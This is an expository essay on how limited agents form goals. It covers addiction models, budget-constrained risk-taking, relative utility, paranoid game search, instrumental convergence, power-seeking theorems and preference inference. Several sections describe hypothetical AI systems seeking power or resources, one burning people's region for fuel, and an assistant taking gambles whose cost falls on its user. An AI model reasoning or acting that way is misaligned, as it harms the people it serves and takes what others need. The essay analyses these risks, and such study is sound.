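Experience can usually correct a stored value. If the saver moved into a damp flat, her estimate of it would soon drop. The neuroscientist David Redish proposed that addictive drugs prevent this kind of correction.

His model, which Redish (2004) sets out in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, starts from temporal-difference learning, in which an agent adjusts a stored value by a fraction of its prediction error. Let $V(s)$ be the stored value of the current state, $r$ the reward that follows and $s'$ the next state. Without discounting, the error is

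$$\delta = r + V(s') - V(s).$$

Suppose a glass of juice gives a reward of 10, nothing follows it, and the agent corrects a tenth of the error each time. The stored value starts at 0, so the first error is 10, which raises the value to 1. The next error is 9, which raises the value to 1.9. As the value approaches 10, the error approaches 0 and learning stops.

On a widely held hypothesis, the brain chemical dopamine carries this error signal. Drugs such as cocaine raise dopamine directly. Redish therefore adds an amount $D$ that no prediction can cancel:

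$$\delta = \max\big(r + V(s') - V(s) + D,\; D\big).$$

If the drug also has a reward of 10 and $D$ is 2, the error never falls below 2. Once the stored value has reached 10, each further dose adds 0.2 to it. It reaches 15 after 25 more doses and 30 after 100, while the drug is still worth only 10. Someone who at first takes the drug only when nothing better is available will eventually choose it over an evening with friends that is worth 14 to her.

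Her choice fits the definition of self-destructive because her reward from the drug never changes. If each dose really made the next one more enjoyable, her choice might reflect an unusual taste.

The evidence for the model is mixed. *Disordered gambling*, a review of research on behavioural addiction, describes recordings from animals giving themselves cocaine. With natural rewards, the dopamine response moves to the cue as the animal learns and disappears from the reward itself. With cocaine, the response occurred at both the cue and the reward, as the model requires. But the review calls the tests in humans "more equivocal". It also objects that the model treats addiction as specific to drugs, when some gamblers behave very much like people with drug addictions without taking any chemical that raises dopamine.

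The formula predicts that even new users will keep taking the drug when they are punished for it. If a punishment of 50 follows a dose, the first term in the brackets becomes strongly negative, but the error is still $D$, so the stored value still rises. *Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit* criticises earlier models for this prediction, because animals become insensitive to punishment only after long use.

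The same paper says that blocking occurs with drugs. In blocking, an animal first learns that a light predicts a reward, and then a tone and the light appear together before the same reward. The animal learns little about the tone because the light already predicts the reward, which leaves no error to learn from. By Redish's formula, a drug always leaves an error of at least $D$, so the tone should gain value and blocking should not occur.

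Rats have also made choices that are hard to reconcile with the model. According to *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, rats preferred saccharin to cocaine, although cocaine raises dopamine much more. This preference developed even as they grew more sensitive to cocaine's stimulant effects. Saccharin has no food value, so preferring it was itself a misfire of an evolved intermediate goal, the taste for sweetness.

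*Addiction as vulnerabilities in the decision process* (Redish, Jensen and Johnson, 2008) describes addiction more broadly, as a decision-making system that performs badly. The 2004 formula is too simple to explain addiction by itself, but it shows how much harm a small error can do when experience keeps adding to it.

### Running out of resources

An agent can run short of money, food or somebody's patience as well as computation. A shortage of this kind changes what is best for the agent, even if it can calculate perfectly. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, study an agent with a budget $b$. Each reward adds to the budget or reduces it, and when the budget reaches zero the agent has to stop for good. It cannot lose more than it has, so a reward of $R$ changes its total by $\max(-b, R)$. With $t$ rounds left,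 the value of a budget is

$$V_t(b) = \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[\tilde{R}_a + V_{t-1}(b + \tilde{R}_a)\big], \qquad \tilde{R}_a = \max(-b, R_a),$$

where $R_a$ is the uncertain reward of action $a$, and the value is zero if the budget or the number of rounds is zero.

The cap on losses encourages gambling, because the agent keeps all of any gain but bears only part of a large loss, while future rounds encourage caution, because the agent can collect gains from them only if it survives. Which effect is stronger depends on the size of the budget and the number of rounds left.

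Their example is an AI assistant whose budget is the user's remaining goodwill. If it falls to zero, the user ends the conversation. Suppose the budget is 10 and there is one round left:

| Action | Possible rewards | Average reward | Average when the agent can lose at most 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Give a moderate answer | 10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
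| Give an extremely detailed answer | 10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

The assistant should give the moderate answer if there is no budget, but the budget makes the extreme answer best, because a result of −100 is then no worse for the assistant than a result of −20. If many rounds remain, an assistant with little goodwill does better by asking harmless questions until it has built up more. In this example, it gives up the extreme answer only when the conversation is somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds long. With a large enough budget, it can ignore both effects and give the moderate answer.

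The assistant does as well as possible by its own rewards when it takes this gamble, so the gamble is not self-destructive, even though it looks reckless. The human it works for bears the remaining 90 points of a bad result. A heavier penalty would not stop the assistant, because it would still lose only 10 points if the designer changed −100 to −1,000. The designer would have to make the safe action more attractive by adding more than 8 points to the reward for a neutral result.

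Jarne Ornia and colleagues assume that the agent plans perfectly, but they point out that limited computation may force an agent to use a shorter horizon than it should. The gamble can then hurt the agent. Suppose the conversation has 1,000 rounds left, but the assistant looks only one round ahead. Starting from a budget of 10, it keeps giving the extreme answer until the budget reaches 50, because that answer scores highest until then. This takes four rounds, and its chance of surviving all four is $0.95^4$, or about 81%. It runs a 19% risk of losing nearly 1,000 rounds worth about 7 points each, an expected loss of roughly 1,300 points.

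The agent could have avoided any risk of reaching zero by asking for more detail until its budget exceeded 20 and giving moderate answers only above that level. It would have given up roughly 90 points on average by doing so.

More thinking can also make an agent gamble. Jarne Ornia and colleagues gave five language models a small betting game. A player starts with $1 and each round can either take a sure dollar or toss a coin to win or lose $10, but must stop when the money runs out. In a three-round game, tossing first leads to a final average of about $6.88, compared with $6.50 for taking the dollar first. The three models with extended reasoning (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) tossed the coin when told they could take as long as they needed, and took the dollar when told to answer quickly. The two models without extended reasoning also took the dollar. In a ten-round game,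 where the sure dollar is the better start, all five took it. The researchers present this as an informal check and do not claim statistical significance.

### When a simple rule is good enough

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued for decades that researchers too readily treat shortcuts as defects. He calls a rule ecologically rational if it fits the environment in which people use it, and holds that simple rules often match or beat complicated ones there. On this view, one has to judge a rule together with its surroundings, rather than by comparing it with the full calculation.

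Ignoring information can help because a complicated method has to estimate more from the data, and with little data the estimates are poor. Suppose the saver, now in her flat, wants to know how much to set aside each year for repairs. The true average for her flat is €1,200, so a rule of thumb of €1,000 is wrong by €200. She could average her own bills instead, but they vary from year to year with a standard deviation of €600, so an average of $n$ bills has a typical error of $600/\sqrt{n}$. After four years that is €300, and she would do better with the rule of thumb. Her own average is as accurate as the rule only after nine years, when its typical error falls to €200.

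The pruning experiment provides a similar example. For the group whose large loss was 140 pence, giving up on a route when it reached that loss was an excellent rule, because it can eliminate almost half the routes and always left at least one of the best. The same rule was bad for the group whose large loss was 70 pence. Someone who watched only one group would therefore judge the volunteers efficient or irrational depending on which group it was.

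Gigerenzer's reply therefore weakens any general claim that shortcuts harm the people who use them. But he also concedes that a rule that works because of one environment may fail in another. If the pipes in the saver's building corrode and her average bill rises to €2,000, the rule of thumb will be wrong by €1,000. The complicated method would not automatically fix this, because an average of sixteen years of old bills would still be wrong by about €800. She needs to notice the change, discard the old bills and start again. Four new bills would bring the typical error back to €300.

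If a person's rule harms her by raising her bills, she will probably notice, because the bills arrive whatever rule she uses. Other rules keep people from seeing the evidence against those rules. For example, someone who stops applying for better jobs after one humiliating interview will not find out that employers have since become desperate for staff.

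## When do these goals set an agent against others?

The applicant who gives up after one bad interview mainly harms herself, but other reasoning shortcuts bring an agent into conflict with people who could otherwise have left it alone.

Suppose two pianists live in a town with one rehearsal room. Like the pianist in the three-state example, each needs it for one week in every 102 on average. If their bookings are unrelated, both will need the room in the same week about once in 10,400 weeks, or 200 years. Now suppose both start to treat rehearsing as an end in itself and never stop. They will both want the room every week, so each can have it only by keeping the other out.

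The town is equally short of rooms in both cases, but how often the shortage matters has changed. If two buyers want the only flat for sale and both would live in it, better reasoning will not end their conflict, because there is still only one flat. The pianists' quarrel, however, would almost disappear if each went back to rehearsing for the sake of concerts.

### Measuring success by comparison

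An agent competes with others most directly when it measures its own success against theirs. Let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be what two neighbours consume, and suppose each subtracts a fraction $a$ of what the other consumes:

$$u_1 = c_1 - a\,c_2, \qquad u_2 = c_2 - a\,c_1.$$

The two utilities add up to $(1-a)(c_1 + c_2)$. When $a = 1$, the sum is zero no matter how much the neighbours consume, so any gain for one is an equal loss for the other.

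| Consumption | Utilities at $a = 0$ | Utilities at $a = 0.5$ | Utilities at $a = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 10 and 10 | 5 and 5 | 0 and 0 |
| 20 and 20 | 20 and 20 | 10 and 10 | 0 and 0 |
| 20 and 10 | 20 and 10 | 15 and 0 | 10 and −10 |

When $a$ is below 1, the neighbours' goals conflict only partly. Suppose a change in the town raises the first neighbour's consumption by 10. At $a = 0.5$, both will welcome the change if the second neighbour's consumption rises by more than 5 and less than 20. At $a = 0.9$, the rise has to be between 9 and about 11. Each neighbour would also pay to make the other poorer, and at $a = 0.5$ would pay up to 50 cents for every euro the other loses.

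If the neighbours are dividing a fixed amount, one can gain only if the other loses, even at $a = 0$. When both could have had more, comparing themselves with each other creates conflict.

Comparison makes no difference to choices that affect only the chooser's own consumption, because she can't change the amount she subtracts for her neighbour's. But it can make those choices harmful. Suppose weekend work gives each neighbour 10 more in consumption, but the effort makes her 8 worse off. Each will do the work, whatever $a$ is. At $a = 0$, both end up 2 better off. At $a = 0.5$, each also subtracts 5 for the other's gain, so both end up 3 worse off than if neither had worked. If only one stopped, she would be 5 worse off instead of 3, so the neighbours are in a Prisoners' Dilemma.

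Larry Samuelson argued in *Information-Based Relative Consumption Effects* (2004) that evolution could favor such a goal because it makes up for what individuals don't know about their surroundings. What other people consume is evidence of what is available.

Suppose a forager gathers 5 kilos a day and doesn't know whether the season is good. The far side of the valley yields 10 kilos a day in a good season and 5 in a bad one, but moving there loses her the equivalent of 3 kilos. If good and bad seasons are equally likely, moving leaves her 2 kilos better off half the time and 3 worse off the other half, so she should stay. But if she sees a neighbour come back from the far side with 10 kilos, she should move. She could work this out from the evidence, but a dislike of having less than her neighbour would lead her to the same choice without any reasoning about seasons.

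The two methods can lead to different behaviour when the forager could also close the gap by tipping her neighbour's basket into the river. This is useless to her if she treats the basket only as evidence, since it doesn't improve the season. But if she dislikes having less than her neighbour, the contents of his basket count against her own payoff, so tipping it out works as well as moving and may be easier.

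The economists Luis Rayo and Gary Becker gave a different reason in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (2007). They treated happiness as a measuring instrument with limited range and sensitivity. If a gauge with ten notches covers incomes from zero to €100,000, each notch stands for €10,000, and its owner can't feel the difference between a job that pays €42,000 and one that pays €47,000. If it covers only €40,000 to €50,000, each notch stands for €1,000 and she can. The gauge is most useful when its range is centred on what she could realistically achieve, and the success of people like her helps to indicate where that is. When they all get richer, the centre moves up, so if she has gained as much as they have, she feels no better off.

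In *The Pursuit of Happiness* (2022), Rachit Dubey, Thomas Griffiths and Peter Dayan tested comparison in simulations. Their reinforcement-learning agents received a reward that depended on the task, on prior expectations and on comparison with a standard. These agents learned faster and did better at many tasks than agents rewarded only for the task, although they were less happy by their own measure. They did worse when the comparisons went unchecked or when they had too many similar options. This supports the idea that comparison can help a learner, but the standard was an aspiration level rather than a rival's possessions, so the simulated agents had no rivals to come into conflict with.

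None of these arguments implies that $a$ is 1, so they don't establish Morris's claim that limits compel agents towards such goals. An agent can also be right to care about rank. If an employer will hire the two best of fifty applicants, an applicant who wants the job has to care how good the others are.

### Assuming that everyone else is allied

A limited agent may also simplify its picture of other agents. In a game with three or more players, a program that plans ahead has to predict what each of the others will do. The standard method, $\max^n$, assumes that every player tries to maximize its own score. The "paranoid" method, which Sturtevant and Korf (2000) describe in *On Pruning Techniques for Multi-Player Games*, assumes that all the other players have joined forces against the program. This turns the game into a two-player zero-sum game.

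Schadd and Winands's *Best-Reply Search for Multi-Player Games* gives an example of how this saves work. Player 1 chooses between moves B and C, and then Player 2 chooses between two results. The paranoid score is Player 1's points minus everybody else's.

| Player 1's move | Points for Players 1, 2 and 3 | Paranoid score |
|---|---|---|
| B | 6, 2, 6 | −2 |
| B | 4, 1, 6 | −3 |
| C | 7, 2, 9 | −4 |
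| C | 5, 2, 1 | 2 |

Under the paranoid assumption, Player 2 picks whichever result has the lower score, so B is worth −3. When the program finds the −4 after C, it can stop before the last line, because C can't be worth more than −4 and B is therefore better. A $\max^n$ program has to look at the last line too. Player 2 gets 2 points from either result after C, so C may bring Player 1 either 7 points or 5. If the program expects 7, it chooses C. If it expects 5, it chooses B, where Player 2's choice would give it 6.

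The savings grow quickly with depth. If each player has $b$ moves to choose from and the program looks $d$ moves ahead, a full $\max^n$ search covers about $b^d$ positions. For $n$ players, a paranoid search covers in the best case about

$$b^{\,d(n-1)/n}.$$

With three players, ten moves each and a depth of 6, the paranoid program examines 10,000 positions instead of a million. If it examined a million, it could look 9 moves ahead. The advantage shrinks as the number of players grows, from 50% more depth with three players to 20% more with six. In the three-player card game Sergeant Major, Sturtevant and Korf found that the two-player reduction examined a third as many positions as their best method for keeping the players separate. Adding bounds on the scores cut the number by another factor of 12.

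Schadd and Winands repeated an earlier contest between the two methods at Chinese Checkers, in which three players race their pieces across a board. They gave each program a quarter of a second per move and mixed the two kinds in every possible seating. The paranoid programs won 58.3% of 600 games, close to the 60.6% in the original contest, even though their assumption about their opponents was false and that of the $\max^n$ programs was more realistic. In later measurements with improved programs at the same speed, paranoid search reached an average depth of 4.9 moves, compared with 3.0 for $\max^n$. Paranoid programs still lead by a smaller margin when both kinds search equally far, so depth explains only part of their advantage.

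Assuming that opponents are allied can still make a program play badly. In Hearts, where players try to avoid points, a paranoid program will accept a certain 5 points to avoid a line in which it might take 6, even if its opponents could inflict the 6 only by letting one of themselves take 13. Its estimates also become more pessimistic the further it searches, because the imagined alliance has more moves to use against it. With unlimited time, it may find that every move loses and have no basis for choosing among them. On a small board of Rolit, a version of Othello for several players, a full paranoid analysis gives the first two players no points and the third player one, for placing the last piece.

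Schadd and Winands tried a milder assumption, that only the opponent with the most damaging reply moves and the others pass. This is also unrealistic and produces illegal positions, but it lets the program reach more of its own future turns. With six players and five seconds a move, both methods searched about five moves ahead. The paranoid search got no further than the program's current turn, while the milder one included two later turns. The milder method won between 71% and 76% of games against paranoid programs at three-player Chinese Checkers, and between 58% and 68% at the capturing game Focus. The results at Rolit were less clear, as the paranoid program won easily with a quarter of a second per move, lost with one second, and was even with five.

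All these games have a winner, so the players were opponents before they simplified anything. The assumption does more harm where people could help one another. Suppose a farmer can lend her tractor to a neighbour, which costs her 1. The neighbour then has to hire someone for the harvest. Hiring the farmer would leave him 3 better off and earn her 4, while hiring a stranger would leave him 2 better off and earn her nothing. If he cares about his own income, he will hire her, and each of them will be 3 better off once the cost of the loan is counted.

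A farmer who plans by the paranoid score expects her neighbour to choose the stranger, because that leaves her at −1 and him at 2, a score of −3. Not lending scores 0, so she doesn't lend the tractor. She wrongly assumes that he would give up 1 to hurt her. Her own score is the comparison formula with $a = 1$, so she would do that to him. She began with no ill will and a need to simplify, but she now acts like an envious farmer, and a neighbour who watches her may reasonably start to plan in the same way.

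### Resources that suit almost any goal

Agents with nothing against each other can still come into conflict because the same things are useful to both. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any sufficiently advanced AI system would try to stay in operation, keep its goals unchanged and acquire resources, unless someone designed it not to. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) develops this into the *instrumental convergence thesis*, which holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue some of the same instrumental goals because these help with a wide range of terminal goals in a wide range of situations. Besides survival and resources, Bostrom lists better reasoning and better technology.

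Omohundro called these tendencies "drives". Bostrom finds the word misleading because it suggests an urge that the agent has to resist. Most people in modern societies file a tax return, whatever they want from life, but nobody has a drive to do it. The thesis is therefore about things an agent pursues as means to its goals, and it doesn't require the agent to mistake them for goals in themselves.

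Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, put the argument into a mathematical model. They divide the universe into regions. The agent's utility is the sum of how much it values the final state of each, and resources from one region let it do more in the others. Let $\Delta u$ be the largest difference that anything in one particular region could make to the agent's utility. Let $u$ be the best total it could get from all the other regions without resources from that one, and $u^+$ a total it could get there with them. If collecting the resources pays for itself and

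$$u^+ > u + \Delta u,$$

then every optimal plan takes resources from the region. When the agent doesn't care about the region at all, $\Delta u$ is zero and any use for the resources is enough.

They illustrate this with a universe made of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or spend one unit to flip a bit. It wants as many 1s as possible in its own region. Suppose that region contains 0000 and a second region, where people live, contains 1111. If the agent burns two of its own bits, it can flip the other two and end up with two 1s. If it burns the people's four bits instead, it can flip all four of its own and end up with four.

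Suppose the agent values each 1 in the people's region at $w$. Leaving the region alone is worth $2 + 4w$ and burning it is worth 4, so the agent burns all of it if $w$ is below 0.5. At $w = 0.6$ it spares the region. But suppose the people have arranged their bits as 1010 and like the pattern. At the same $w$, the agent does best by keeping their two 1s and burning their two 0s for fuel. It still ruins the region for them, because it values the 1s there and not the pattern.

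The agent in this model finds the best possible plan. Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that the result may have little bearing on what a particular limited algorithm would do, since it may never find that plan. They suggest that limited agents might have convergent goals of their own, such as acquiring computing power or the answers to hard calculations, which would be of no use to an agent that could already calculate everything.

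### Counting goals instead of solving for plans

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) use counting to make predictions about an agent that plans badly. Their simplest example comes from Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can get either a cherry or an apple. They take any three different utilities, such as 10, 5 and 0, and assign them to the three outcomes in every possible order.

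| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

Four of the six orders favour staying alive. Pac-Man would go right under most goals because more outcomes lie that way, and we can see this without knowing which goal he has. Turner and Tadepalli count going right as seeking power, in the sense of keeping more options open.

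An earlier paper by Turner and others showed this for agents that choose optimally. The newer paper assumes *retargetability* instead. Suppose that every setting of an agent that leads it to A can be rearranged in $n$ different ways that lead it to B, and that no two settings produce the same rearranged setting. Then, among all the rearrangements of any setting, at least $n$ times as many lead it to B as to A.

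The argument covers some very poor decision-makers. A Pac-Man that goes for its best outcome 80% of the time and otherwise picks one at random is still more likely to survive than to die under four of the six orders. Turner and Tadepalli also describe a rule that takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only if the number is 1. This rule doesn't involve goals, yet five of its six settings keep Pac-Man alive. Their counterexample is a rule that chooses death at every setting. A pure habit is like that rule, since it stays the same whatever the agent's goal is. So the argument applies to limited agents whose behaviour still depends on their goals, but not to the crudest shortcuts.

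The count gives every order equal weight, but designers don't choose goals at random. If a designer nearly always chooses one of the two orders in which death is best, Pac-Man will nearly always die. Pac-Man's survival also takes nothing from any other player. To conclude that an agent keeping its options open will take them from others, we must also assume that those options depend on things only one party can have. Turner and Tadepalli say they are speculating when they suggest that future systems would take power from humanity.

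### Not knowing what one will need

A limited planner has a reason to collect more options than a perfect planner would. Suppose an agent wants to reach a goal worth 10. Only one of four routes leads there, each route needs a different tool, and each tool costs 1. An agent that can work out the right route buys one tool and ends up with 9. An agent that can't has a one-in-four chance of reaching the goal with one tool, which is worth 2.5 − 1 = 1.5. Each further tool adds another 2.5 for a cost of 1, so this agent buys all four, leaves three unused, and ends up with 6.

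Four such agents share a town whose shop has one tool of each kind. Each agent needs a different tool, so there are enough for everyone. If the agents can all foresee their routes, each buys only the tool it needs. If they can't, the first to arrive buys every tool and the other three get none, and the agents' total falls from 36 to 6.

A shed where agents could borrow a tool on the day they need it would solve the problem without improving any agent's reasoning. The first agent hoards only because it has to choose before it knows its route and doubts that it could get the tool later. People hold more cash when they can't count on a loan, for much the same reason.

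This agent wants only four tools. A fifth would be worth nothing to it, so it would give a spare to anyone who asked. If it came to value tools in themselves, at 1.2 each, it would gain 0.2 from buying a fifth at a price of 1, and the same from buying the thousandth. It would then never have enough tools, so it would keep buying for as long as anyone sold them at that price, and it would have a reason to refuse to lend them.

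Bostrom argues that a pure means may have no such point either. A very capable agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips might have miscounted them, so it checks, and then checks again. If success is worth 10, the chance of an error is 1% and each check catches nine errors in ten, the first check is worth 0.09, the second 0.009 and the third 0.0009. These amounts never reach zero. If each check has a downside of 0.01, the agent checks once and stops. If checking has no downside and the agent has nothing better to do, it never stops, and it keeps acquiring resources to check with.

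How much an agent leaves for others therefore depends on how difficult it is to pursue a given means, and limited agents usually find it difficult. Their limits give them more reason to want a reserve but also make it harder to build. Bostrom notes that an agent without easy ways to gather or use resources may not find it worth gathering more. An agent among rivals of similar power may find that they have already secured everything.

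### Room for others

John Wentworth and David Lorell think the usual view of instrumental goals is too pessimistic. In *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals* (2025), they argue that a subgoal comes with an implied requirement to keep the rest of the plan workable. They imagine someone who cares only about baking one chocolate cake and has run out of cocoa. If cocoa were his terminal goal, he could smash the eggs and melt the oven on the way to the shop. Because cocoa is only a means to the cake, he has to get it without ruining anything else the cake requires.

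This difference counts against assuming that an agent will pursue every subgoal without restraint. The tool buyer who gives away the fifth tool shows the same restraint. But this restraint protects only what the plan needs. The baker has no reason to spare the oven once the cake is done, and he never had a reason to spare a neighbour's kitchen that he needed only for its eggs. The agent in the world of bits also treats its resources purely as means. It burns the people's region because nothing else in its plan depends on that region.

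An agent's plans often involve other people, because they have things to trade. Benson-Tilsen and Soares discuss several writers who expect powerful AI systems to be peaceful. Some of these writers think that trade and cooperation are convergent goals. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model does predict trade, as long as the agent gains more by trading than by taking things by force. Another writer thinks that resources are so plentiful that such systems would leave us alone. They reply that plenty elsewhere doesn't protect a region if the agent still gains by taking from it. Each square metre of land receives around ten million joules of sunlight a day, which an agent could use on top of whatever it finds in space.

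That condition depends on how far the agent looks ahead as well as on how strong it is. Suppose two villages trade, and each gains 5 a year from it. If the smaller village leaves its grain store unguarded, the larger could seize grain worth 20, but the trade would end. Over ten years the trade is worth 50, so a village that looks ten years ahead leaves the store alone. A village that looks three years ahead values the trade at only 15, so it takes the grain. If the store held grain worth 60, the far-sighted village would take it too.

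In this case, an extra terminal goal can prevent conflict. Bostrom points out that an agent may miss good deals if its partners can't trust it, so it may have reason to make keeping its commitments a terminal goal and to let others verify that it has. Suppose the short-sighted village came to value keeping its word for its own sake, and gave this a value of 6. Leaving the store alone would then be worth 15 + 6 = 21 to it, slightly more than the grain, and the trade would continue through the years it can't foresee.

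## How can the goals of an imperfect planner be inferred?

The smaller village sees only that its neighbour leaves the grain store alone. It can't tell whether the neighbour looks ten years ahead, or only three but values keeping its word. It can tell once a good harvest raises the value of the grain from 20 to 30. A neighbour that looks ten years ahead still leaves the grain, because ten years of trade are worth 50, but one that looks three years ahead takes it, because three years of trade and keeping its word are together worth only 21.

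If the neighbour also leaves the 30 alone, the village still can't conclude that it is far-sighted. A neighbour that looks three years ahead and values keeping its word at 35 would reach the same total of 50, so it would behave like the far-sighted one no matter how much grain was in the store. To tell them apart, someone would have to change the trade. If each village gained 10 a year from it, the far-sighted neighbour would give it up only for grain worth more than 100, and the short-sighted one for anything above 65.

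An AI system that learns what people want by watching them has the same problem, because people plan imperfectly. Marklund and colleagues point out that when an assistant sees someone pick vegetables over ice cream, the right response depends on her reason. It should cook vegetables more often if she enjoys them, but look for a healthier ice cream if she chose them for her health.

Anyone who asks what an AI system or an animal wants faces the same problem. *Goal-directedness* gives the example of a wasp caught in a trap baited with sugar water. Assuming that the wasp wants to be in the trap predicts where it ends up better than assuming that it wants sugar. The same reasoning would imply that a chess player who loses most of her games is trying to lose. The essay proposes explaining behaviour by a goal together with limits on what the agent can calculate, know and believe, so the observer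 has to infer both the goal and the limits.

### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that an agent's behaviour can't determine both its reward function and its *planner*. A planner is anything that turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all of the agent's skill, shortcuts and biases. The result holds even if the observer already knows the agent's whole policy, so watching the agent for longer wouldn't help.

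A planner and a reward are compatible with a policy if the planner produces that policy when given that reward. Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that every reward is compatible with every policy, given a suitable planner. They prove this with a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed policy.

Inverse reinforcement learning, the study of how to infer rewards from behaviour, has other ambiguities, but they do less harm. Doubling every reward leaves the agent's preferences unchanged. Different rewards can lead a perfect planner to behave the same way in one environment, but an observer can tell them apart by watching it in enough others. Observing more environments doesn't help when the planner is unknown. An assistant that acts on its best guess may therefore do very badly. Whatever it does, its shortfall under some compatible reward is at least half the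 largest shortfall possible. Hedging doesn't avoid this. If the best act under one goal is the worst under the opposite goal, and vice versa, an assistant that tosses a coin to choose between the two acts falls short by half the maximum on average under either goal.

A planner that ignores its reward looks contrived, so one might hope to exclude it by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Each row of this table explains everything the far-sighted neighbour does:

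| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Looks ten years ahead and picks the best plan | Grain and trade |
| Looks ten years ahead and picks the worst plan | The same amounts with a minus sign |
| Follows its fixed policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything |
| Does whatever pays most at once | 1 for whatever the policy does, 0 for anything else |
| Does whatever pays least at once | −1 for whatever the policy does, 0 for anything else |

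The last three explanations are degenerate because they merely restate the policy, but they are still simple. The shortest compatible explanation yields the policy when its planner is run on its reward, and the instruction to do this is short. A few more lines of code turn the policy into any of the degenerate explanations, so each of them is at most slightly longer than the shortest compatible explanation.

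The second row is even easier to construct. It negates both the reward and the planner from the first row, and the two minus signs cancel, which leaves the behaviour unchanged. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish an agent that skilfully pursues a goal from one that has the opposite goal and skilfully acts against it.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true explanation of a person is much longer than the degenerate ones. Their evidence is the amount of detail in human bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A true explanation would have to include the strength of each such effect. The result about opposite goals doesn't depend on this conjecture.

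A program's length depends on the language it is written in, and one could devise a language in which the true explanation is a single character. The proof requires a language in which operations such as "put a minus sign in front" are short, as they are in ordinary programming languages. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that counting running time as well as length doesn't help much.

### What an observer has to assume

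People infer one another's goals every day and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. They call these *normative assumptions* because they concern what counts as a sensible goal or a mistake.

Researchers usually infer an agent's goals by assuming that it plans well apart from random slips. Such an agent, called Boltzmann-rational, chooses each action with a probability that grows exponentially with the action's value. This assumption makes inference possible, but it treats repeated mistakes as preferences, so someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit will seem to want to smoke.

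One could instead assume that human shortcuts made the best use of limited computation in the environment where people evolved, and infer a good deal about the planner from that. But Armstrong and Mindermann object that this assumption requires human goals to be roughly the same as evolution's, which they are not.

An observer may also be able to look inside the agent. In one example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and decides to call with a strong hand. She may want the money, or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win. The two rewards are exact opposites here. If Alice is a program, one version might estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it is above a half, while another might estimate it from Bob's confident manner and call if it is below a half. Reading the code would show which goal she has, provided that the variable labelled "chance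 of winning" actually represents her chance of winning. Establishing what the parts of a brain represent is much harder.

### Building particular mistakes into the model

An observer who knows which kinds of mistakes an agent tends to make can infer the agent's goal and mistakes together. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) did this in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* for false beliefs and for *hyperbolic discounting*, a way of valuing delayed rewards that leads people to abandon their plans. A hyperbolic discounter divides the utility of anything $d$ steps away by $1 + kd$, where $k$ measures its impatience.

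Suppose $k = 1$, a doughnut is worth 10 and a meal at a vegetarian café is worth 16. When the doughnut shop is three steps away and the café five, the doughnut counts for 10/4 = 2.5 and the meal for 16/6 ≈ 2.7, so the agent sets out for the café along a route that passes the shop. At the shop's door, the doughnut counts for 10 and the meal, two steps further on, for 16/3 ≈ 5.3, so the agent goes in. A *naive* agent doesn't foresee this change of preference, while a *sophisticated* agent does and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

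In the model, the agent chooses action $a$ in state $s$ with probability

$$P(a \mid s) \propto e^{\alpha\, EU(a)},$$

where $EU(a)$ is the discounted expected utility given the agent's beliefs, and a larger $\alpha$ means fewer random slips. Let $\theta$ stand for everything unknown about the agent: its utilities, its beliefs, $k$, $\alpha$ and whether it is naive or sophisticated. The observer gives each possible $\theta$ a prior probability and updates it by Bayes' rule:

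$$P(\theta \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid \theta)\, P(\theta).$$

Evans and colleagues applied a model with hyperbolic discounting to three outings by an agent, who ate at a doughnut shop on two of them and took the long way round to a café on the other. The model assigned a probability of 0.59 to the agent preferring the café. A model without hyperbolic discounting inferred that the agent preferred doughnuts and had gone to the café by mistake.

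Of 50 people who saw the same outings, 54% thought the agent preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 points, so an even split is possible and the result is only weak support for the model. The model better matched people's explanations of single outings. When they saw an agent take a longer route, some suggested it had been heading for a noodle shop and didn't know the shop was closed. The model also ranked this among the most likely explanations. But the experiments compare the model with human guesses about an imaginary agent, and Evans and colleagues themselves call for a better standard.

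The observer also has to choose which kinds of mistakes to include in the model of the planner. If someone buys doughnuts because she misread the café's prices, an observer whose model includes only impatience will conclude that she is impatient.

### Inferring plans that stop short

A limited planner can make many different mistakes because it stops thinking too soon. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, therefore model the search itself. Their agent looks for a route to its goal until it has examined a randomly chosen number of positions, which averages about 38 in most of their tests. It then follows the most promising partial plan it has found and searches again when the plan runs out.

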